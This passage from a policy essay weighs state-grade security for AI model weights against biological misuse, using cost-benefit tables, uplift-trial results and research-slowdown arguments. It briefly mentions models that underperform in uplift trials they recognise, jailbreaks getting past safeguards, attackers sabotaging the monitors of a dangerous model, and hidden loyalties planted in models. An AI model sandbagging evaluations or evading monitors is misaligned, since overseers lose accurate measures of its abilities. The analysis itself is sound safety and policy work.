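The most direct reply is empirical. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous cases described as tradeoffs between risks and concluded that only a few were real tradeoffs. In many cases, regulators could have chosen a safer alternative at the time, and in some, the supposed new risk never appeared. Regulators could often have foreseen and avoided the side effects by looking for alternatives, assessing the impact or consulting more of the people affected. Hansen and colleagues conclude that such tradeoffs are no reason to reject the precautionary principle.

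Graham and Wiener (2008) published a critical comment under the same title. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener followed with a rejoinder on the empirical evidence. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because deaths from side effects are real even when the regulator overlooked a safer alternative that would have avoided the tradeoff.

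The review is a good reason to distrust lists of alarming side effects, and Wiener had conceded ten years earlier that some claims about tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated". It is weaker evidence about the side effects of SL5, because its cases came from health and environmental policy. Its practical lesson still applies, so before accepting that security must slow research or increase secrecy, a developer should check whether SL4, better hardware or the removal of dangerous training data would provide most of the protection with less disruption.

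### Does repaired precaution become cost-benefit analysis?

Each repair makes the principle easier to defend but less distinctive. A developer that must check for side effects, compare catastrophes and choose the cheapest adequate measure does much of what a cost-benefit analyst does. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. These results show how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any tradeoff between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Most people accept some tradeoffs of this kind, since a company that allowed no increase in catastrophic risk for the sake of useful work could hardly let its own staff use the model.

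Steel thinks an important difference remains. As Manson summarises the argument, cost-benefit analysis approves a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, so gaps in the science can delay action indefinitely. Steel would reject any decision rule with this effect. His criticism applies more to an agency that waits for firm estimates than to one that will act on rough ones.

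Manson fears that Steel gives precaution too large a role. Steel would let it influence how scientists judge evidence, which decision rule a government adopts and how regulators apply that rule, so the same possible harm could count two or three times. A developer could make this mistake by choosing a pessimistic estimate of uplift, demanding a large safety margin because uplift is uncertain, and then using maximin.

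A defender of precaution can still distinguish it from ordinary expected-value reasoning by giving bad outcomes extra weight, which Buchak allows even where the probabilities are known. This does not require considering only the worst case. But the extra weight must apply to every catastrophe, including one that securing the model might help to cause.

The case for quantifying these risks is that people compare them anyway. Esty argues that if nobody compares the risks openly, public fear and lobbying may decide the matter. Woo (2012), in *Comment on "Uncertainty"*, sees practical merit in measuring the benefits that a precaution gives up, so that others can check the decision. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues that governments should judge uncertain dangers by cost-benefit analysis. Its example is removing asbestos from buildings, which is enormously expensive, creates new cancer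 risks, and can do more harm than leaving the asbestos in place.

Numbers can also mislead, because the errors in several rough estimates multiply. A total of expected deaths omits things people reasonably care about. *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (Sunstein 1996) mentions whether people chose the risk, how much they dread it, how fairly it is shared and whether it falls on future generations. Most of the people a pandemic would kill never agreed to the risk, which may justify more protection than the expected deaths alone would suggest.

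Technical analysis also carries a political danger. Esty describes environmentalists' fears that it favours industries that can afford experts and undervalues benefits that are hard to measure. AI companies are in an especially strong position because they run many of the tests and hold much of the data. Esty replies that interest groups find it harder to distort an open analysis than a decision made without one. This reply is persuasive only if outsiders can see the companies' evidence, which heavy secrecy would make less likely.

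Steel also complains that the study of tradeoffs counts only bad side effects and so favours doing less. Manson points out that this is a criticism of the method's users, not of the method. Wiener's more recent work explicitly counts unintended benefits. State-grade security could have several such benefits, since it would also hinder thieves who wanted a model for cyberattacks or AI research.

Wiener thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for disasters that could end civilisation, because nobody could learn from the first one. He adds that analysts must still check whether the precaution could lead to another such disaster.

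### The net test

Wiener's aim is to maximise the difference between the reduction in the target risk and the increase in countervailing risks. He treats the direct cost separately, because a free measure may have terrible side effects and an expensive one may have none. With the cost added, a developer should adopt state-grade security only if

*reduction in target risk > sum of countervailing increases + direct cost*.

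The reduction in target risk is *p* × *d* × *H*, where *p* is the probability that uplift is large, *d* is the amount by which security reduces the chance of an attack if uplift is large, and *H* is the harm an attack would do. An unintended benefit counts as a negative increase. The direct cost covers buildings, equipment and staff. Earlier examples included slower work in the cost, but here the harm from slower safety research is listed separately to avoid counting it twice.

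The following numbers are illustrative. An attack does 1,000 units of harm, as before, and every other effect is an expected loss in the same units. An expected loss of 10 from the race, for instance, could mean a one-percentage-point higher chance of some other disaster that does 1,000 units of harm.

| Quantity | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that uplift is large (*p*) | 30% | 15% |
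| Reduction in the chance of an attack if uplift is large (*d*) | 7 points | 4 points |
| **Reduction in target risk** | **21** | **6** |
| Slower safety research | 3 | 3 |
| Deeper secrecy | 2 | 2 |
| More intense race | 4 | 10 |
| Direct cost | 5 | 5 |
| **Total on the other side** | **14** | **20** |
| **Net result** | **+7** | **−14** |

State-grade security passes the test on the first set and fails it on the second, and neither set is obviously absurd. Two people could therefore agree on the test, the harm of an attack and the price of the security, and still reach opposite conclusions.

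Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter most. Starting from the first set, the security fails if:

- *p* falls below 20 per cent;
- *d* falls below about 4.7 points;
- the harm of an attack falls below about 670 units;
- the loss from the race rises above 11 units; or
- the direct cost rises above 12 units.

The first three would need to fall by only about a third, while the loss from the race would have to nearly triple and the direct cost more than double. With these numbers, a developer would therefore learn more from better estimates of uplift and of how well the security works than from a more exact budget.

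The effect on the race could still change the result, because nobody can be sure whether the security would intensify the race or calm it. In the second set, the losses would outweigh the benefit even if the security had no effect on the race, since the other losses come to 10 and the benefit is only 6. But if the security calmed the race and so prevented 5 units of harm, the net losses would fall to 5, slightly less than the benefit.

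When the possible disasters are of similar size, the decision depends on how much the security changes the chance of each, however terrible a pandemic would be. If every disaster in the table, including those caused by a race or by slower safety research, did ten times as much harm, the direct cost would hardly matter. The results would be +115 for the first set and −95 for the second, so the verdicts would stay the same. The scale of a pandemic can justify spending a great deal of money on security, but not accepting a larger increase in the chance of an equally bad disaster.

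A positive score also doesn't justify full state-grade security (SL5) if another measure scores higher. Imagine a lighter package, roughly SL4, that reduces the chance of an attack by 3 points if uplift is large, adds 1.5 units of countervailing risk and costs 1 unit. With the second set of numbers, it scores +2, compared with −14 for SL5. With the first set, it scores +6.5, only half a unit less than SL5. Someone who accepts the first set therefore has a strong case for much better security than companies have today, but only a slight case for preferring SL5 to the lighter package.

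## How large the biological risk is and how much of it state-grade security would remove

The result of the net test depended mostly on the probability that uplift is large and on how much state-grade security would reduce the chance of an attack. Researchers have run several controlled trials of uplift since 2025. Nobody can run a trial of how much security would reduce the chance of an attack, so estimating it requires working out what a thief could do with a stolen model and what an attacker could use instead.

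### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a complete plan. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. The average score was 25 per cent with the internet alone, 42 per cent with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

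Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, which contributed to the ASL-3 decision.

The caution was reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on both averages, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans from everyone with a model would have produced a ratio of 4.

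Someone with a good plan is also still far from having a weapon. Anthropic itself calls written trials much weaker substitutes for real situations, where people need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

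The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the models made no visible difference. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

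The trial could easily have missed a large effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By a standard calculation, if 6.6 per cent of people finish without models, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, about four times as many as took part.

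The participants' records help explain the modest benefit. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. But the models tested are now about a year and a half old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

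Models help novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants were assigned less rigorously than in the laboratory trial, since ten of them alternated between working with and without models.

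Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well, or whose software needs less from them, might get more help from the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with at least a basic technical background, so trials with complete novices may understate the uplift relevant to it.

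### Help for people who are already experts

The evidence on skilled teams comes mainly from developers' own tests. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, according to the system card, the technical document released with the model in September 2026. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

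Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five small teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with specialists. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge in planning, though nobody tested whether the plans would work.

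The model also had serious weaknesses. It overstated what its designs could achieve, made some tenfold errors of scale, and gave figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon, but treated it as able to help with known weapons, while acknowledging that this was hard to establish with full confidence.

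In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement about novel weapons "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and a thief would have the model without those safeguards. This statement weakens Anthropic's original reason for leaving state programmes out of ASL-3, which was that its models would add little for them.

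The gains have continued since then. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that this method will identify the first model to cross it. He wants Anthropic to explain what result would count as crossing it.

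A poor test score is also not always evidence of low ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models quickly approach perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests, which can then no longer be used to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable.

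### Alarm and scepticism

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND think models were already dangerous in 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describes conversations in which three 2024 models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They also dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, arguing that a determined person can learn much of what a project needs from written instructions and that safety tests which assume otherwise create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb.

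Their conversations had no control group, so they show that the models could supply the answers, but not that a novice would succeed by using the models. The laboratory trial supports part of their argument. More than half of the participants with only the internet grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 95 per cent of participants with newer models failed to complete the central tasks.

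Sceptics doubt both the threat and the studies used to support it. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research available by late 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular concern. In the two largest exercises, 45 people at RAND and 100 at OpenAI made plans with or without a model, and neither exercise found a statistically significant benefit from the model. An earlier, more alarming study had no comparison group working without a model. Peppin and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs more than information. The attacker must obtain materials and equipment, make the agent and spread it, and by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

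Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods has held up better than their conclusion about the risk. Two of the later trials found clear benefits in planning and computer work, and Anthropic's experts now report saving time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warn that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. But nobody has yet measured uplift across a whole project, from obtaining materials to releasing an agent, which is the kind of analysis Peppin and colleagues asked for.

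The alarming view supports the case for state-grade security less than it first appears to. One of the three models that Brent and McKelvey tested was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. If that model is enough to guide an attacker, securing newer weights can remove only the additional uplift that newer models provide. The sceptical view also leaves some reason for security, because even if today's models do little for a novice, their successors may do much more.

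### Three routes from theft to attack

A state could steal a model for its own weapons programme, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent that. The states best able to get past SL4 probably need the model least, since they tend to have many scientists and some have advanced models of their own. A poorer state with fewer experts would gain more, but SL4 would be more likely to keep it out. Any state would also have reason to hesitate to use a contagious weapon, because it could kill the state's own people and provoke retaliation.

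Skilled and state-backed users have some interest in this kind of help. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from Anthropic's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that the users included state-backed research groups. Research on dangerous organisms often has peaceful purposes, so the cases do not prove that there was a weapons programme.

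A state's stolen copy could also reach someone else through a gift, a sale or a second theft. Preventing the original theft would still require SL4 or SL5, but the people who end up with the model may be less skilled and have less reason for restraint. The developer could not control how well the state guarded its copy. The state would have reasons to guard it, because a wider leak would end its advantage and might arm its enemies. Any estimate of how often these reasons would be enough to prevent a leak is a guess.

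A criminal or terrorist group could steal the weights directly. SL3 should stop this kind of attacker, so higher levels add a margin of safety against it. The group would also need enough computing power to run a very large model, which it could rent, though that would be expensive for a small group.

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the second route. Suppose uplift is large and a state has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights at SL3, 33 per cent at SL4 and 14 per cent at SL5. Suppose also that a non-state group's chances are 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent. The last three columns give the resulting chance of an attack, in percentage points.

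| Route | Chance that a theft leads to an attack | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses its copy | 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A state's copy reaches others | 18% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| A non-state group steals a copy | 40% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | **10.0** | **7.0** | **3.0** |

These totals match the earlier examples, in which SL5 reduced the chance of an attack from 10 to 3 per cent and the lighter package reduced it by 3 points. About 85 per cent of the benefit of going from SL4 to SL5 comes from copies that a state passes on or loses. If the chance that such a copy leads to an attack were 2 per cent instead of 18, the totals would be 3.6, 1.7 and 0.8. SL4 would then provide about two-thirds of SL5's protection, up from three-sevenths in the table. Someone who expects states to guard stolen models carefully therefore has much less reason to pay for SL5 on biological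 grounds.

### What an attacker could use instead

The table assumes that an attacker without stolen weights has nothing comparable. In practice, substitutes exist, and each good one reduces the uplift from theft.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the most important substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that these models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found them 6 to 10 months behind in tests during 2025. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but for cyberattacks, not biology, and it cautioned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

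Suppose an open model appears eight months after an equally useful closed one. In the earlier example of waiting to build security, each year without protection added 2 percentage points to the chance of an attack if uplift was large. Protecting the closed model for those eight months would then avoid about 1.3 points of risk, almost seven-eighths less than the 10 points that five years of protection would avoid if there were no open model.

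Eight months of protection would still give governments time to improve the screening of DNA orders, prepare vaccines or decide whether anyone should publish a model with the same abilities. If developers guard each new model, attackers will also always be months behind the frontier. The delay matters most for novel weapons, because the first model that can replace a scarce expert will probably be closed, and if someone stole it immediately, defenders would have no time to prepare. Developers of open models could lengthen the delay by removing dangerous biology from the training data.

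An attacker could also try to copy a model through distillation, which means sending the hosted model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. No level of weight security prevents this, because the attacker never touches the weights. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and it would lack whatever the hosted model refused to discuss. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for both distillation and biology, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so anyone trying to copy its knowledge of dangerous biology would have to get past both. A copy with only general reasoning skills could still be dangerous if the attacker then trained it on biological research.

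Jailbreaking takes fewer resources than either theft or distillation. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants in their study had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. Only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about models with such classifiers. A jailbreak that soon stops working is also a poor substitute for stolen weights in a project that takes months.

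Developers can mistakenly leave easier ways to misuse a model than stealing its weights. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out even an attacker interested in known weapons. Protecting the weights at SL5 would not have changed what these users could do.

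Weight security and safeguards on the hosted model are each less effective without the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available to verified organisations that apply. A thief who took the weights would bypass both the safeguards and the application process. But if jailbreaks became easy, few attackers would need to steal the weights, and protecting them would prevent little biological harm.

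The balance can change with each product decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, to reduce false alarms, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, while continuing to block work in virology and toxicology. The change gives scientists more help without making theft much less attractive, provided the remaining blocks cover the most dangerous work. If they miss something important, attackers may get what they need as ordinary customers, without stealing the weights.

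### Attackers with AI of their own

AI could make RAND's 2024 classification of attackers out of date by giving small groups some of the skilled labour that only states could once afford.

AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of its simulated company networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network.

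This is a large change, but it does not make a criminal group as capable as a leading state. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, it solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the highest category, "Elite". OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Even a model with that ability could not do everything an intelligence agency does. States can also recruit or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and enter buildings. Much of SL5 is meant to prevent such operations.

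In the cases it has investigated, Anthropic found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A group that once had the resources for one careful attempt on an AI company might now make many. Defenders have AI too, and an AI company can use its newest model to look for flaws before anyone else has access to that model. This advantage is smaller against physical intrusion and bribed employees, where better software does not help much.

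The effect differs between routes. If AI made a non-state group four times as likely to steal the weights at every level in the table, the total chance of an attack would rise to 16 per cent at SL3, 8.2 per cent at SL4 and 3.6 per cent at SL5. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would then avoid 7.8 points of risk, compared with 3 without that increase. Better-equipped criminals are therefore a stronger argument for reaching SL4 soon than for going on to SL5. They also mean that a system that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer keep out the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

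### Which findings would be enough

The weak principle requires credible grounds for expecting serious harm, but not proof. The existing findings meet that condition for known weapons. Opus 4 more than doubled the scores for written plans, novices with models were about four times more accurate on computer tasks than those without them, and Anthropic cannot confidently place its current models below its own threshold. The laboratory trial found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. The grounds are weaker for novel weapons, but Anthropic's statement about well-resourced attackers is enough to justify preparing.

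A critic could set a stricter condition and require demonstrated harm before anyone acts. A large trial in which models clearly raised the number of people completing a whole laboratory project would meet that condition, and so would an attack that investigators traced to a model's help, but neither exists.

Under the strong principle, a model qualifies for restriction until its developer can show that it is safe enough, and no published trial would yet let a developer show that. The most convincing evidence would be a trial of the current model without safeguards, in which several hundred people with some training in biology took part and an outside body set the limit on acceptable uplift beforehand. The range in the 2025 laboratory trial reached 2.62, so models from that time would have passed with a limit of 2.8, the figure Anthropic used for written plans, and failed with a limit of 2.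 Such a trial takes months, and developers release new models every few months, so a developer would probably have to test an early version or show that the new model was no more capable than one already tested.

Evidence of uplift alone is not enough to decide which level of security is proportionate. If only novices benefit, most of the danger comes from jailbreaks, theft by non-state groups, and copies that a state steals and then lets others obtain. Jailbreaks call for better safeguards on the hosted model, and theft by non-state groups calls for SL3 or SL4. Only the third danger gives much reason for SL5. If experts benefit, theft by a state is dangerous even if the state keeps the model to itself, which is why Anthropic ties its SL4 recommendation to novel weapons. A credible report that a state had stolen a model and let it reach an armed group would be stronger evidence for the biological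 case for SL5 than another trial with novices.

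## Whether state-grade security slows safety research

In the net test, slower safety research counted against state-grade security, at an illustrative 3 units. Safety research means work on keeping AI models from acting against the people who use and control them, including detecting deception and limiting what an untrustworthy model can do. If security slows this work a great deal, a developer's staff could have a poor understanding of their own model, even if nobody can steal it.

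### How the work would slow down

Dan Braun, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants AI companies to have state-proof security but thinks many people in the field underestimate how much it would slow research of every kind. The most important drawback, in his view, is that fewer people could use the newest models. Each additional user, human or AI, and each new type of experiment gives an attacker another way in.

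Approvals would slow researchers who still had access. A researcher might have to wait for permission to run an experiment or install a tool, or for someone to unlock a workspace that a security system had frozen by mistake. Suppose a project needs 40 experiments in sequence, each taking two days. A one-day wait before each experiment would extend the project from 80 working days to 120. The delay would be smaller if the researcher could run several experiments at once.

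Restrictions on software would also slow research. Braun guesses that researchers at a leading company use a very long list of programs, many of them maintained by hobbyists. The company could pay extra engineers to write replacements, but new internal tools often contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public ones because fewer people have used them. A skilled attacker might be able to exploit those flaws.

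Researchers would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. They could not freely use the newest models as assistants if the company did not yet trust those models, and this restriction would slow their work more as AI does more of the research.

Some of these losses come from protecting research ideas rather than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, finds that protecting research insights from highly capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. A thief who wants help with a biological weapon can run a stolen model without knowing how its developer trained it. A company worried only about biological misuse could therefore let its teams talk fairly freely and avoid some of the losses that Braun describes.

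### Why safety research may lose more than capabilities research

Braun suspects that strict security would slow safety research more than capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. Nobody has a general theory of how to make AI safe, so safety researchers mostly learn by testing the most capable model available. They try a form of safety training and see how the model responds, or look for gaps in a system that monitors it. Capabilities researchers can try many of their ideas on small models first, but safety researchers can't use small models to study behaviour that appears only in the strongest ones.

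Limits on outgoing data would make interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, especially hard. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and its developer caps outgoing data so that copying them all would take a year. About 5.5 gigabytes could then leave each day. At roughly four bytes per token, that is more than a billion tokens of written answers, so the cap would barely affect someone who studies what the model writes. But an interpretability researcher may want the numbers the model computes along the way. If the model computes 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers, at two bytes each, every token produces 2 megabytes. The daily allowance would then cover fewer than 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text.

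The researcher could analyse those numbers next to the weights and take out only a summary. But the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights, and all code must be tested and signed before it runs there. A large training run can use much the same code for weeks, so the delay matters little. Interpretability researchers often change a few lines, look at the result and change them again, so they would face the delay each time.

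Two other provisions of the draft could hinder safety work in particular. The company must screen all incoming data for hostile content, including jailbreak attempts, and hold back whatever the screening flags. Safety researchers collect jailbreaks to test models against them, so their files are among the most likely to be held for human review. The draft also suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. People who look for signs of deception often read that reasoning, so they would have to run their monitoring programs inside the enclave.

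However, some of the same rules also protect safety research. Braun thinks sabotage may be much easier than theft, because a developer has to let in large amounts of outside data. A state that corrupted the system monitoring a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe without taking the weights. Screening takes up researchers' time but gives them more reason to trust their results.

Braun concludes that companies should accept the delay to safety research, calling it "minimal" for anyone developing technology that might cause extreme harm. Braun is mainly concerned about AI that could match human researchers and scheme against its developers. Biological misuse alone is a weaker reason to accept the delay, and weaker still if open models will soon offer similar help.

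### What weight security takes from other security work

Security staff are limited too, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic may have assigned too many of them to the same problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the February 2026 rewrite, he credits the old policy with building up the company's security capacity but says it concentrated effort on a few measures, above all limits on outgoing data. He still considers those limits "a pretty good bet", but he worries that Anthropic underinvested in "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. He also thinks the company would probably have met the narrower reading of ASL-3, which doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, without any limits on outgoing data.

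An incident in April 2026 illustrates the concern. Contractors got into Mythos Preview and used the model without taking its weights, so a cap on outgoing data could not have stopped them. This one incident doesn't prove that Anthropic would have fixed the flaw if it had spent less on the cap.

Karnofsky made a broader argument in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He distinguished confidentiality, which means keeping attackers from getting the model, from integrity, which means keeping them from tampering with it. Protecting the weights at a few companies does little if thieves can steal from the others, he argued, but integrity helps even when only a few companies invest in it. If ten companies have similar models and attackers have sabotaged seven, the world is much better off for having three reliable ones.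 Karnofsky, who stressed that he is not a security expert, was considering putting more emphasis on integrity.

Preventing tampering does less to reduce the risk of biological weapons, since a thief can use a model just as well if nobody has tampered with it. It matters more for safety research, because a hidden loyalty planted in a model could mislead everyone who tests it. Many security measures help prevent both tampering and theft, but when the two goals compete for the same engineers, a developer that prioritizes preventing theft may leave its safety research less trustworthy.

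### Designs that keep research possible

Brundage concedes that restricting access leaves fewer people to spot problems, and that AI research depends on conversation in a way that maintaining an old nuclear weapon may not. He replies that researchers, like customers, can nearly always work through a narrow interface without direct access to the weights. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for public software that shows companies how to let staff query and fine-tune models in this way. That would cover much of the work Braun worries about, such as trying out new safety training, but it would help interpretability research less.

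The SL5 draft follows a similar plan. Thiergart and colleagues say they aim to preserve the speed of innovation, and they reserve the strictest rules for the enclaves. In the wider isolated network around the enclaves, researchers could prototype quickly with code that has not had a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment. AI models could also run experiments there.

The cap on outgoing data makes this freedom possible, but the cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out. In the earlier illustration, a model a tenth of the size would have a daily allowance of only about 0.55 gigabytes. Small, efficient models are therefore harder to protect with a cap without hindering researchers, and the draft calls for other controls where the size difference is too small.

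RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models that have already been trained. The facilities would be divided into strictly separated parts, with data diodes that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. RAND believes that developers could build such centres now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The newer judgement applies to a much narrower kind of facility, with limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A standard set of safety tests could run in such a centre, but the fixed software would hinder researchers who rewrite their code every day.

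| Design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights | In use at Anthropic, below state grade |
| Isolated working environments | On trial at Anthropic |
| Enclaves with hardware limits on outgoing data | Draft standard |
| Secure inference data centres | Proposed, with detailed design and prototypes still to come |
| Public software for secure querying and fine-tuning | Proposed |

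Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also records that the company had begun two "moonshot R&D" projects by April 2026. The company's trials of isolated working should show more, and sooner, about how much isolation slows research.

Moving from SL4 to SL5, which adds the isolated network, would probably cause most of the delay. Stopping at SL4 would still make interpretability research harder, because SL4 limits outgoing data, but it could spare many other researchers the full burden.

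### Evidence from pathogens, weapons laboratories and census data

No one has published a measurement of how much state-grade security slows AI safety research. No researchers or outside evaluators have worked under SL5, so none could report on it in a survey. The 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner accepted was a judgement, and the 50 per cent slowdown that Brundage called untenable for a company was hypothetical. The nearest measurements come from other fields.

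After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, and the government vetted everyone with access. A team at Carnegie Mellon University compared the number of papers published per million dollars of funding before and after the change (results reported in Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before | After | Fall |
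|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| Comparison pathogen (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The Carnegie Mellon team described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*. That overstates the effect of the rules, because output per dollar also fell for the pathogen the rules did not cover. If output per dollar for anthrax and Ebola would have fallen at that same rate without the rules, then the rules multiplied the cost of a paper by about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Even these figures may be too high, because funding for research on biological weapons rose sharply after the attacks and new laboratories take years to publish.

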